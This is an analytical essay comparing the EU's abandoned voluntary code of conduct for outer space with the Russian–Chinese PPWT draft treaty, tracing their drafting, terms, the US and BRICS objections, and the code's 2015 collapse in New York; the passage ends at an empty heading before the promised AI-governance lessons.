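# The EU's failed code of conduct for outer space, the rival Russian–Chinese treaty draft, and their lessons for AI governance

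## What was the European code, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In 2008 governments received two rival proposals for keeping armed conflict out of outer space. In February, Russia and China presented a draft of a binding treaty, usually called the PPWT, to the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. The treaty would ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. In December, the European Union published a voluntary code of conduct for all space activities, military and civil. Russia and China revised their draft in 2014, but negotiations on it have never opened. The EU took its code through several drafts and rounds of consultation until July 2015, when delegations from 109 states met at UN headquarters in New York for what the invitation called multilateral negotiations. On the first day they changed the programme to a "non-negotiating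 mode", as the chair recorded in his summary, Marchisio (2015), *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, and the code never opened for signature.

### The gap in the Outer Space Treaty

Both proposals addressed an omission in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law. The treaty bars its parties from stationing nuclear arms or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and from militarising the Moon or other celestial bodies. Its weapons bans do not cover conventional weapons in orbit, such as a gun mounted on a satellite, or missiles launched from the ground at satellites. The treaty does commit states to "peaceful purposes", but *Soft Law's Failure on the Horizon* (Beard, 2017) explains that the prevailing reading of that phrase allows any military use that is not aggressive.

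The line between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction is less clear in orbit than on the ground. Falcão Serra (2020) points out in *The Legal Framework for Conventional Military Activities in Outer Space* that a single missile strike on a satellite scatters fragments at very high speed. Those fragments can break up other satellites, whose fragments break up more, until whole regions of space become unusable (the "Kessler syndrome").

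In *The Diplomacy of Space Security*, Meyer (2014), a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, notes a second defect, which is that the treaty's drafters created no body to monitor or support it. By 2014 the treaty had 100 parties, and they had never held a meeting.

### Two resolutions and a stalled committee

States disagreed about how to fill the gap long before the two proposals. In 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions with different priorities. In resolution 36/99, which the Soviet Union led, it asked the Conference on Disarmament for a treaty, based on a Soviet draft, against stationing any weapons in space. Western states sponsored resolution 36/97 C, which called for an "effective and verifiable agreement" focused especially on anti-satellite weapons (those that damage, destroy or disable satellites).

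Reitmann (2025), in *The History of PAROS*, traces the difference to what each side feared. Moscow worried that American missile defences in orbit would weaken its nuclear deterrent, while Western interest in limiting anti-satellite weapons grew out of both superpowers' tests. The two approaches also cover different weapons. A ban on stationing weapons in space depends on where a weapon is based, so it would not cover a missile launched from the ground at a satellite. A limit on anti-satellite weapons would, because it depends on what a weapon can hit.

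From 1982 the Assembly passed a yearly resolution on the "prevention of an arms race in outer space", or PAROS, and the Conference on Disarmament took up the subject. Its members took three years to agree on a committee, which started work in 1985 and held general discussions instead of negotiating. For a decade delegates discussed definitions, verification and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as advance notices and data exchanges, by which states show that their intentions are peaceful). China, Russia and several developing countries pressed for a treaty. Some Western governments answered that there was no arms race in space and that existing law was enough. By the end, Reitmann writes, the members could not even agree that an arms race was looming.

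The committee lapsed after 1994. The Conference acts only by consensus, on procedure as well as substance, and an attempt to revive the committee in 1995 failed because of disagreements over the programme of work for the Conference as a whole. Delegates have discussed space since then, from 2018 in a dedicated subsidiary body, but they have not negotiated. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will, in *Negotiations on International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, blames the United States for blocking the start of negotiations. Meyer attributes the failure to the consensus rule and the dispute over the wider programme. Both can be right, since the consensus rule blocks work only when a government objects. The yearly resolution kept passing. In 2013 nobody voted against it and only the United States and Israel abstained. Meyer describes the exercise as "quasi-ritualized".

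### China's test and the request for proposals

The United States and the Soviet Union had both suspended anti-satellite tests in the mid-1980s. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, in such a test, and the United States demonstrated the same ability early in 2008. Meyer says these two events roused governments from their complacency.

The debris from the Chinese test was the more lasting problem. In 2008 it made up more than a quarter of all catalogued objects in low Earth orbit, according to NASA figures that Beard cites. Nicholas Johnson, the chief scientist of NASA's debris office, called the satellite's destruction by far the worst break-up in fifty years of spaceflight. He expected many of the pieces to stay in orbit for a century or more because the satellite broke apart at such a high altitude.

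Beard writes that the Chinese test "inspired" the European code, but the dates only partly support this. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 61/75 on confidence-building measures in space on 6 December 2006, a month before the test, and the Secretary-General then asked member states for "concrete proposals". The EU replied on 18 September 2007 with the idea of a code. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/203* (2015) gives the resolution as the starting point. Its recitals do not name the test, though they express particular concern about debris "irrespective of its origins". Delegates had also already discussed codes of conduct at length in the old Geneva committee.

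The resolution probably prompted the EU to propose the code, with the test adding urgency. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, in *宇宙活動に関する国際行動規範* ("International Code of Conduct for Space Activities"), cites both the test and the difficulty of getting any new binding treaty through the existing UN bodies.

EU governments wrote the first drafts in 2007 and 2008 and agreed on a text in June 2008, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities Fact Sheet* (2014). Their ministers approved it on 8–9 December that year. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions and draft Code of Conduct for outer space activities* (2008) set the aim of reaching a text "acceptable to the greatest number of countries".

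### What subscribing states would have promised

The European Union's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014), dated 31 March, followed more than five years of consultation. It applies to everything that a subscribing state, or a company under its jurisdiction, launches into Earth orbit or beyond. The EU circulated its last draft in May 2015, for the New York meeting.

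The code first sets out four principles. States may explore and use space freely for peaceful purposes. They refrain from the threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter, but keep their right of self-defence. They cooperate in good faith to avoid harmful interference with one another's activities, and they take "all appropriate measures" to keep space from becoming an arena of conflict. Subscribing states then reaffirm a long list of existing treaties and UN guidelines.

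The central pledge is in section 4.2. States resolve to refrain from any action that directly or indirectly damages or destroys a space object, unless the action is justified by imperative safety considerations (above all a danger to human life or health), the reduction of space debris, or the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence. A state that acts under an exception should create as little debris as practicable.

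Repeating the 2007 test would have broken this pledge, because destroying an old weather satellite to test a weapon creates a lot of debris and neither protects lives nor responds to an attack. Building the same weapon, deploying it, or firing it at an empty point in space would not have broken the pledge, which restricts only damage. Meyer found no specific limit on security-related activities in the nearly identical draft of September 2013, and he reports critics' view that the exceptions are "large loopholes".

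An earlier version of the pledge had narrower exceptions and appeared alongside a stricter pledge. Comparing the 2008 and 2014 texts with the Council of the European Union's *Revised Draft Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2010) shows how the commitments changed.

| | December 2008 | September 2010 | March 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the pledge against damage | Debris reduction; imperative safety | The same, plus self-defence | The same, with the UN Charter as the wider ground |
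| Deliberate destruction that may leave long-lived debris | States "will" refrain | States "commit to" refrain | No separate pledge; states limit long-lived debris from routine operations as far as practicable |
| International rules on radio frequencies | States abide by them | States abide by them | States "improve adherence" to them |
| Who receives notice of risky events | Affected subscribing states | Affected subscribing states | All affected states |
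| Regular meetings | Every two years | Every two years | Every year |

The second row shows the largest loss. In 2008 the EU proposed a promise, without exceptions, not to destroy objects in orbit if this might create long-lived debris. By 2014 that promise was gone, and only section 4.2, which allowed three justifications, covered deliberate destruction. The remaining debris provisions were the limit on routine operations and a resolve to carry out the UN's Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines, which the General Assembly had endorsed in 2007. Over the same years, the cooperative parts of the code grew, with wider notice and more frequent meetings.

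### Before a risky manoeuvre

Under the 2014 draft, a subscribing state should have national procedures for minimising the risk of accidents and collisions. If it plans to move a satellite close to another country's, it should take "appropriate measures" to reduce the risk, then notify every state the manoeuvre could affect, whether or not that state has joined the code. It could send the notice through ordinary diplomatic channels or through a central point of contact, a small secretariat that would pass it on. If it uses the secretariat, it should say which states it thinks are at risk.

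If the other country has subscribed and has reason to believe that the manoeuvre breaches the code and threatens its satellite, it may ask for consultations. Both sides then resolve to talk quickly enough to reduce or remove the danger. A third state facing the same risk may join if both the others consent.

The draft sets no minimum notice period and does not specify what data, such as orbits and times, a notice must contain. The operator does not have to wait for a reply, and the other country cannot forbid the manoeuvre. The duty to notify applies only "to the greatest extent practicable", and the state planning the manoeuvre judges what is practicable and whether there is any risk to report.

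Subscribing states would also have given notice of launches, predicted collisions, break-ups that leave measurable debris, dangerous re-entries, and malfunctions that make a crash or re-entry much more likely. After an incident, they could have sent a team of experts to study it, but only if all subscribing states at the meeting agreed and the states involved endorsed the team. The experts would have relied on information that governments volunteered, and their findings would have been advisory.

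Each year, each state would share, "where available and appropriate", its space policies and strategies (including those on security), its main programmes, and its procedures for preventing accidents and debris. Visits to launch sites and invitations to watch launches were optional.

The yearly meeting would review and develop the code by consensus, and any change to the text would need written consent from every subscribing state. Meyer warned that this rule could reproduce the paralysis of the Conference on Disarmament. Voronina (2015), in *International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, found the unanimity requirement unusual even among binding agreements, and odd in a document meant to evolve with practice. The point of contact would keep a database and support the meetings. The draft leaves open where it would be based and who would pay for it, and Voronina observed that it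 would have no authority even to remind a state that a notice was missing.

### The case for a voluntary code, and the objection to it

The EU chose soft law, which means written commitments that are not legally binding. By 2008 this was the usual way to make rules for space. The last general space treaty was the 1979 Moon Agreement, and Beard counts only sixteen ratifications of it.

Reitmann sums up the attraction of a non-binding code as a lower "barrier to entry" and the prospect of faster results. A government could join by notifying the point of contact, and it would not risk a legal claim if it later failed to comply. This mattered because the EU wanted as many governments as possible to join, including the large space powers.

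A code about behaviour also avoids the question of what counts as a space weapon, which had occupied the Geneva committee for years. A spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris can just as easily wreck a working satellite, and any satellite that can steer can ram another. A weapons ban has to sort such objects into permitted and forbidden, whereas the code dealt with the harm, whatever device caused it. Jacek Bylica, the EU envoy in charge of the code, argued in early 2014 that rules on debris and collisions make sense only if they cover every craft "regardless of their payload". Falcão Serra counts the same choice among the reasons for the code's failure and thinks the EU relied too heavily on soft law to avoid the key definitions. He has a point, because a state worried about weapons in orbit would have got nothing from the code until somebody used one.

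Meyer saw the most promise in the code's yearly meetings, point of contact and regular consultations. The Outer Space Treaty had provided none of these, and he thought they might build enough trust for stronger agreements later.

One objection to the code is that nothing would make a state keep its word. The best evidence comes from a similar agreement, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which states give notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Its 134 signatories reported only 13 per cent of the launches it covered in 2009, and neither Russia nor the United States reported any, according to figures that Voronina cites. Those figures cover only one year, but the European code relied on the same kind of voluntary notice and extended it to many more events. Voronina expected notifications under the European code to be "a precious rarity".

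Beard goes further, arguing that soft law makes commitments less precise and weakens the obligation to keep them, so it is a poor tool for arms control. He recommends binding agreements among the leading space powers instead. But legal force alone would not have solved the problem. The Outer Space Treaty is binding and has no monitoring system, and the Russian–Chinese draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

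Governments could also pursue voluntary and binding rules together. In 2013 a UN group of governmental experts under a Russian chair agreed that voluntary measures could form a basis for binding ones, and it endorsed pursuing political commitments such as a multilateral code of conduct. China's delegation told the General Assembly that autumn that voluntary measures could "by no means substitute" for a new treaty.

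## What did Russia and China propose instead, and why has it stayed blocked?

Russia and China presented their idea for a treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in June 2002, the same month the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That 1972 agreement limited the defences Washington and Moscow could build against each other's missiles, including interceptors based in space, so that neither could start a nuclear war and expect to escape retaliation. After that, no treaty stopped the United States from putting interceptors in orbit, because the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction there.

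The 2002 working paper proposed to close that gap by banning the placement of weapons in space and the use or threat of force there. Reitmann notes that it cited the end of the 1972 treaty as a reason for urgency. It still accepted military satellites for navigation and communication, other "defense-related" activities in space, and the right of self-defence. Much of it came from Soviet drafts from 1981 and 1983. Russia and China turned the paper into a full draft treaty, the PPWT, in February 2008 and revised it in June 2014.

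### The terms of the 2014 draft

The Russian and Chinese ambassadors in Geneva submitted the revised draft treaty in *Letter dated 10 June 2014* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014). The draft defines a "weapon in outer space" as a space object or component "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of objects" in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground. The definition also covers devices made to kill people or to damage parts of the biosphere on which humans depend. A device is "placed in outer space" if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of such an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently.

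The draft treaty defines "use of force" more narrowly, as "any action intended to inflict damage on an outer space object" that belongs to another state. A threat of force is a clearly expressed intention to do this.

Parties would promise not to place any weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects. They would also promise not to take part in, or help others with, activities that defeat the treaty's purpose. The draft keeps the right of self-defence.

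The parties would recognise the need for verification measures, which "may form the subject of an additional protocol". Until they agreed on one, they could share information voluntarily. A new executive organisation would hear complaints and arrange consultations. If those failed, it could rule that a state had violated the treaty and then take the matter to the General Assembly or the Security Council. In the Security Council, Russia, China and the United States could each veto any action against themselves. The draft also leaves the organisation's membership and rules to a later protocol.

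The treaty would enter into force after twenty ratifications, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This protects Russia and China from having to give up weapons that the United States keeps. It also means the treaty would bind no one without American ratification, even if the Conference on Disarmament overcame its deadlock and every other government ratified.

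The 2008 version had the same entry-into-force rule and also postponed verification. The main changes in 2014 were to the ban on force. In 2008 "force" meant hostile actions against space objects, including actions that temporarily disrupted their functioning or changed their orbits. The 2014 ban covers only actions intended to damage objects belonging to another state that is party to the treaty. Russia and China also dropped a clause that set the lower edge of space at 100 kilometres, and they replaced the executive organisation's vaguer duty to take steps to end a violation with a power to refer disputes to UN bodies.

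### Four cases under the treaty and the code

The European code restricted harmful behaviour, while the PPWT would ban both attacks and a class of objects.

| Case | PPWT, 2014 draft | European code, 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A missile from the ground destroys the launching state's own satellite | Allowed | Breaks the pledge against damage unless an exception applies |
| A debris-removal craft with a robotic arm | Probably allowed; using it to damage another party's satellite is banned | Allowed, with notice of risky approaches; damaging a satellite breaks the pledge unless an exception applies |
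| A missile interceptor stationed in orbit | Banned, even if never fired | Allowed; the pledge restricts only damage to space objects |
| Jamming a satellite's signals | A purpose-built jammer in orbit is banned; jamming from the ground is probably allowed | No specific ban; a general principle against harmful interference |

In November 2021, Russia used a missile to destroy one of its own old satellites. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of debris, which Reitmann reports were still causing tens of thousands of close approaches to other satellites months later. The test would not have violated the PPWT. The missile did not go into orbit, so it was not a weapon "in outer space", and the satellite was Russian, so destroying it was not a use of force. Reitmann asks whether states would agree that damage from such debris counts as force. The 2014 wording suggests that it does not, because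 the launching state would have to intend the damage.

Under the PPWT, whether a robotic arm counts as a weapon depends on what its builders intended. On the usual reading, an arm made to grip dead satellites is not a weapon, whatever harm it could do. The draft gives no test for when a change of software or mission "converts" such a craft into a weapon. A literal reading might even ban genuine debris removal, since a craft built to drag old satellites down to burn up is built to destroy objects in space. Russia and China saw part of this problem in 2014 and added that stopping another state's uncontrolled object at that state's request is not a use of force. They did not add a duty to give notice before approaching someone else's satellite. Existing law has no explicit duty of that kind either, as Raju (2026) points out in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the Stockholm International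 Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

The interceptor is the clearest case for the PPWT because its makers build it to destroy missiles, and its design does not hide that purpose. The code's pledge protected objects launched into orbit or beyond, so even firing an interceptor at a ballistic missile would probably have fallen outside it.

The 2014 revision weakened the draft treaty's coverage of jamming. A ground station can drown out a satellite's signal for an hour without damaging the satellite. The 2008 definition of force covered such temporary disruption, but the 2014 definition does not. Such actions appeal to armed forces because they are hard to trace. Reitmann gives the example of a Russian cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022, which disrupted the control of 5,800 German wind turbines and cut off internet access for tens of thousands of people in Europe.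 Neither text clearly prohibits such an attack.

Neither document barred a government from accepting the other. A state that accepted both would have given up debris-making tests under the code and orbital interceptors under the treaty, but the large military powers did not want to give up both.

### American objections and the replies to them

The United States calls the PPWT "fundamentally flawed". According to Raju, it objects that the draft does not define a space weapon comprehensively, does not cover the full range of threats to satellites, and has no robust system for compliance and verification.

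The complaint about the range of threats is mainly about ground-based anti-satellite missiles. China had used one to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007, a year before it and Russia tabled the draft. No state was known to have an interceptor in orbit when they tabled it. The draft would have let China keep its missile, improve it and test it again on its own satellites.

Moscow and Beijing reply that the ban on force protects satellites against attack from anywhere, including the ground. The text supports them, since its definition of force does not depend on where the attacker is. But the PPWT still allows states to own ground-launched missiles as long as they do not fire them at other states' satellites, much as the European code did for every weapon. Russia and China consider that restraint too weak for weapons in orbit, so it is hard to see why Washington should find it sufficient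 for weapons on the ground.

Russia and China have argued that states could agree on the ban first and work out verification when it becomes technically and financially practical. They have a point that verification is difficult. Reitmann notes that checking objects in a remote and hostile environment could be very expensive, and that the growing military use of commercial satellites makes weapons harder to tell apart from other craft. The United States and other governments answer that postponing verification goes against the practice of American–Soviet and American–Russian arms control.

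The American position is stronger here, because a ban on placing weapons depends on verification more than a ban on destroying satellites does. Radars in several countries can detect the debris from a destroyed satellite, but they can't show what a satellite was designed to do. The Outer Space Treaty's lack of a monitoring body became a practical problem in 2024, when US officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. That April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty, and China abstained.

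The objection about definitions is fair but weaker, because any definition will misclassify some dual-use spacecraft. Better drafting could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### The worry about missile defence

The treaty stems from Russia's long-standing fear, shared by China, that missile defence could weaken its nuclear deterrent. Even a defence that couldn't stop a full-scale attack could have this effect. If the United States struck first and destroyed most of an opponent's missiles on the ground, a fairly modest shield might stop the few that survived. An opponent who believes this has reason to build more missiles or prepare to attack the shield.

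American governments long described their missile defences as protection against "rogue states" such as Iran and North Korea. President Trump dropped that limit in January 2025. His executive order called for a system, later named Golden Dome, to defend the whole country against any foreign missile or air attack, including one from China or Russia. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, the weapon that the PPWT most plainly forbids.

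Raju reports that many experts consider interceptors in orbit neither reliable nor effective, and that independent cost estimates run from $161 billion to $542 billion, against the $175 billion that Trump has announced. Russian and Chinese military planners still have to allow for the chance that the system improves. Interceptors could probably also hit satellites, so even a poor missile shield could be a serious anti-satellite weapon.

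A Russian official said that the Golden Dome plan "puts an end to the prospects of strategic offensive arms reduction", and in May 2025 Russia and China condemned it jointly. Their objection is partly convenient, since both were already modernising their nuclear forces, and Raju does not treat it as certain that Golden Dome will change their arsenals. Still, the United States now plans to do what they said worried them in 2002.

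The Obama administration rejected the 2014 draft even though it had no programme to station interceptors in orbit, which suggests that Washington's objections were not always a cover for this ambition. But since 2025 the United States has had a reason for refusal that no redrafting can remove, because a PPWT with perfect definitions and strict inspection would be worse for Golden Dome than the current loose draft.

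### Pledges and votes

While the treaty made no progress in Geneva, Russia promoted a simpler pledge. In 2004 it declared that it would not be the first to place weapons in space, and since 2014 a yearly General Assembly resolution on "no first placement" has encouraged other states to make the same commitment. Roughly 35 states have joined. Like the EU's code, the pledge is not legally binding. It shares the treaty's weaknesses but lacks the provisions that partly addressed them, which were a definition of a weapon, a ban on force and a procedure for complaints. These omissions were among the reasons the United States voted against the resolution and EU members withheld their support.

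American opposition also hardened in the wider UN debate. The United States abstained on the yearly PAROS resolution in 2013 but voted against it in 2018. It argued that a resolution acknowledging the PPWT was "hollow and hypocritical" when China and Russia had themselves made space a domain of war. In November 2025 it voted against the resolution again, joined only by Israel, while Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the PPWT "a failure" and said including it in the resolution was "counterproductive".

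In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. That December the General Assembly called on all states to do the same, but Russia and China voted against the resolution, which covered tests that the PPWT permits. By the end of 2025, each side had voted against the limit the other most wanted.

### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", which no American official had acknowledged before. He did not say what they were or how they worked (Catalini, 2026, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). They may not fire anything, because American doctrine on fighting in space also includes electronic and cyber attack. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, said the weapons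 could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association reads this as a hint that they might be used to disable other countries' satellites when those satellites support military operations, as well as to protect American satellites.

If these devices were designed to disrupt satellites, the PPWT would ban them even if they aren't physically destructive. The European code would have allowed the United States to deploy them. The announcement also undercuts the "no first placement" pledge, because a government that has promised only not to be first can now say that another country was.

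Russia first responded publicly that there was still time to stop an arms race, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). In early October, Russia and Belarus issued a joint statement in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. They opposed placing weapons of any kind in space and singled out Golden Dome, as Vesti.ru (2026) reported in *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе* ("Russia and Belarus oppose militarisation in space"). On 21 October, Russia went beyond "no first placement" and urged all UN members to make national and international legal commitments not to place any weapons in space. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported the proposal in *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* ("Russia proposes that the UN adopt commitments not to place weapons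 in space").

Within days, by the American account, China tested a weapon of this kind. According to *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), Reuters reported the test on 1 December, citing anonymous sources, and a Pentagon official confirmed that the department was "aware" of it. Three days later Reuters added that a Chinese satellite had fired at a missile launched from Earth. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for "the first time ever" and that its "brazenness" had surprised him. *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (AsiaOne, 2026) dates the test to late October.

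*New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) identifies the satellite as Shiyan-33. Independent observers have matched its path to a reported missile test from the Taiyuan launch centre on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed the link. It is also unclear whether the missile was a target and, if it was, whether the interception succeeded. Paparo described the ground launch as an attempt to hide what the satellite was doing. His claim that this was the "first time ever" is open to doubt, because the US military had earlier accused Russia of firing a projectile in orbit.

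Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no dangerous debris field. If they are right, and if the test damaged no satellite, it would not have broken the European code's central pledge. It would still have violated the PPWT, because an interceptor on a Chinese satellite is a weapon in outer space under the definition that China's ambassador signed in 2014. The 2007 and 2021 tests, by contrast, were consistent with the treaty that China and Russia were proposing.

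China is not bound by its own proposal, and it can point out that the United States had refused the treaty for years and had announced its weapons in orbit weeks earlier. Meink, in turn, pointed to China's conduct. He said on 5 December that the United States had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would too, but that after decades of Chinese tests further restraint would be "irresponsible". He confirmed that the United States has tested weapons in space but declined to say what kind.

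## Why did the code collapse in 2015, and was drafting it outside the UN to blame?

American opposition blocked the Russian–Chinese treaty, while Russia, China and a wide group of developing countries were the main opponents of the European code. Many of these countries objected as much to how the EU had drafted the code as to its contents.

### A text written in Europe

The idea was older than the EU's proposal. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote a first code of conduct for space in 2002, and groups from Russia, France, Canada and Japan helped to refine it, as the institute's co-founder Michael Krepon recalls in *How Much Longer for a Space Code of Conduct?*

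EU governments took up the idea in 2007 and drafted the code among themselves. They consulted the United States, Russia and China in 2008, according to *The Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Marta, 2010). They turned to Brazil, India, Japan and others only in 2009, after EU ministers had approved a text.

The EU avoided UN forums because it feared that the code would get stuck in the Conference on Disarmament. Krepon's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) gives the example of a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, which had stalled there for almost two decades. Marta thought the fear was reasonable, but she advised the EU to explain it to other governments and to seek a General Assembly resolution welcoming the code, so that critics could not dismiss the code as a regional project.

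### What Washington rejected in 2012

On 12 January 2012 Ellen Tauscher, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told reporters that the United States was "not going with" the European code because it was "too restrictive". The press reported this as a refusal. Grego (2012) wrote in *Code-Talking* the same day that, if the reports were true, the refusal would be a "disappointing mistake".

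Five days later Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would work with the EU and others on an international code. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Toward an International Code of Conduct for Space* takes the two statements together to mean that the United States rejected the EU's text for the time being but supported an international version. That is the better reading, since American officials later took part in the consultations.

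Tauscher's deputy for space policy, Frank Rose, said afterwards that she had been talking about the drafting process more than the substance. His explanation is only partly convincing, because Clinton, in a statement that the Stimson Center reproduced, ruled out any code that "in any way constrains our national security-related activities in space". Taken literally, that condition would exclude almost any useful limit on attacking satellites.

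The administration was also under pressure from Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Backs Efforts to Draft Space Code* describes a letter of 28 January in which four senior Republicans welcomed the administration's refusal to sign the EU draft. They worried that an international version might still lead to an arms control regime that "binds the United States without approval of Congress". A treaty needs the Senate's consent, but a president can join a voluntary code without a vote. If enough states follow the code out of a sense of legal duty, its rules can become binding customary international law. Beard shares this concern and calls the resulting conflict between the executive and Congress unprecedented.

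Gregory Schulte, a Pentagon official, had already said on 19 January that nothing in the code would stop the United States from developing, testing or deploying missile defences, on land or in space. His assurance did not settle the Republicans' doubts, and it is unlikely to have reassured Moscow or Beijing.

American doubts left the code without a strong sponsor outside Europe, though they were not what stopped it in New York three years later. Krepon says State Department officials never gave it a "full-throated endorsement", because President Obama's priorities were a nuclear treaty with Russia and then Iran's nuclear programme.

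### Kiev, Bangkok and Luxembourg

In June 2012 the EU relaunched the code in Vienna as an international project open to all states. *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code* (Farnsworth, 2014) attributes the change to complaints from Brazil, India and others that the drafting had not been inclusive. The EU hoped to hold a diplomatic conference by the end of 2013, then to finish by the end of 2014, but missed both dates.

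More than 80 states took part in three rounds of consultations. The first, in Kiev in May 2013, began badly, according to Irsten's *The consultation process for the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space*. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States had already endorsed the project, while Russia, China, India, Brazil and many other Latin American states complained that the EU had not consulted them enough. Irsten thinks the process became more open after Kiev, but the main disagreements continued through the later rounds in Bangkok in November 2013 and Luxembourg in May 2014.

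The African delegations in Bangkok agreed a common position on access to space, which was that the code must not make it harder for countries without space programmes to start them. They also wanted help with technology and training. The EU added language on this after the Kiev meeting, and Russia and China resisted it, even though they were seeking the same countries' support against the code.

States also disagreed about the venue. Egypt, Pakistan, the Philippines, Russia and Sri Lanka wanted to use an existing UN forum. EU members answered that those forums had limited membership, so a separate process could include more states. That was true of the Conference on Disarmament, but every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly. The African states asked in Luxembourg for the finished code to come under the UN, but they did not insist that the UN host the negotiations.

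The Luxembourg draft added a line to the preamble on the importance of preventing an arms race in space. Farnsworth's *Fate of Space Code Remains Unclear* quotes Krepon's view that the line might be a gesture to reluctant governments but "clearly wasn't enough" for Moscow and Beijing. In July 2014 the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS) called for consensus-based negotiations within the UN, with no deadline. The EU therefore had a year's warning of the demand that stopped the code in New York.

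In October 2014 the EU told the General Assembly that it was ready to negotiate. Farnsworth reports that it had sent its negotiating proposal to some UN members but had neither published it nor formally submitted it to the UN Secretariat. This was a poor start with governments that already complained about a lack of openness.

### Five days in New York

The UN's disarmament office helped organise the meeting of 27–31 July 2015, but no UN body had authorised a negotiation. On the first day, the BRICS delegations issued a joint statement demanding "a proper and unequivocal mandate, without specific deadlines", and the meeting switched from negotiation to discussion.

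Marchisio, the Italian law professor in the chair, recorded more agreement than the outcome suggests. Delegates saw value in a code and thought it should be voluntary. They also thought it should leave arms control to the UN's disarmament bodies. They disagreed about self-defence and, above all, about where to negotiate:

- The Conference on Disarmament was deadlocked and geared to binding treaties.
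- The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space had the technical expertise, but it dealt with civil activities and also had limited membership.
- The General Assembly included everyone and could cover both civil and military questions.

One view was that the EU already had a mandate, because the UN General Assembly had welcomed a UN expert report that endorsed work on such codes. This argument was weak, since welcoming a report does not authorise a particular negotiation. Another view was that willing states should finish the code themselves and leave it open for others to join. Marchisio concluded that a new Assembly mandate had the most support.

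The EU did not ask the UN General Assembly for a mandate that autumn, although the chair's summary had suggested it. Meyer (2017), in *Dark Forces Awaken*, finds this telling. Jacek Bylica, the EU envoy, instead told the Assembly in October that the discussions would "help the international community to move forward". Meyer took this to mean that the EU had done its part and was leaving the code's fate to others. No other government took it over.

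In January 2016 Mallory Stewart of the US State Department became the first American official to publicly call the process "unsuccessful". According to Arms Control Today's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016), she blamed the lack of agreed definitions of a space weapon and of peaceful use. It is puzzling that she blamed the lack of a weapon definition, since the EU had designed the code to work without one. Her point about peaceful use is more persuasive, because many governments wanted the code to cover only peaceful activities and could not set that limit without agreeing which activities were peaceful.

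### The objections to the text

The most common objection was to the code's references to self-defence. China and Russia wanted the EU to remove them, along with everything else on security and weapons. Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Pakistan joined China in arguing that the references could encourage an arms race. Krepon traces the worry to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States had defended as anticipatory self-defence. If that argument justified a preventive war on land, a government might use it to justify striking satellites first. He replies that the UN Charter already protects the right of self-defence, and so does the Russian–Chinese draft treaty.

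This reply is convincing against Russia and China, but less so against Brazil or Mexico, which had not written the treaty. The treaty also paired the right with a ban on weapons in orbit, whereas the code made it a justification for destroying a satellite. The EU had added that justification in 2010, after four rounds of talks with Washington. The change helped to satisfy the Americans, but it also gave other governments their favourite argument against the code.

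The dispute over self-defence probably would not have ended the code on its own. In Luxembourg, China offered to keep a reference to the UN Charter if the EU dropped the words on self-defence, and Canada and Germany supported the idea. Dropping them would have changed little in law, because the Charter already contains the right.

Negotiation could probably also have eased the fear of limits on access. The African states were asking for assurances and technical help, and the EU had started to offer both. Earlier consultation might have settled much of their concern.

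The preference for a treaty was harder to accommodate. Russia and China announced their revised draft treaty during the Luxembourg meeting, and Irsten suggests that they criticized the code because they wanted to promote the treaty. They had reason to see the two as rivals, since Rose had said in 2012 that the United States regarded the code "as a pragmatic and responsible alternative to the PPWT" and would not negotiate on the treaty.

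Governments had already raised the main objections in Kiev ten months before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, so the annexation did not cause them, though it may have made compromise harder. Meyer lists growing strategic tension among the causes of the wider decline in space diplomacy, but his evidence is American alarm about Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons. Ukraine sided with Russia in wanting a code limited to peaceful uses, although it may have taken that position before the annexation.

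### Obstruction or a bad design?

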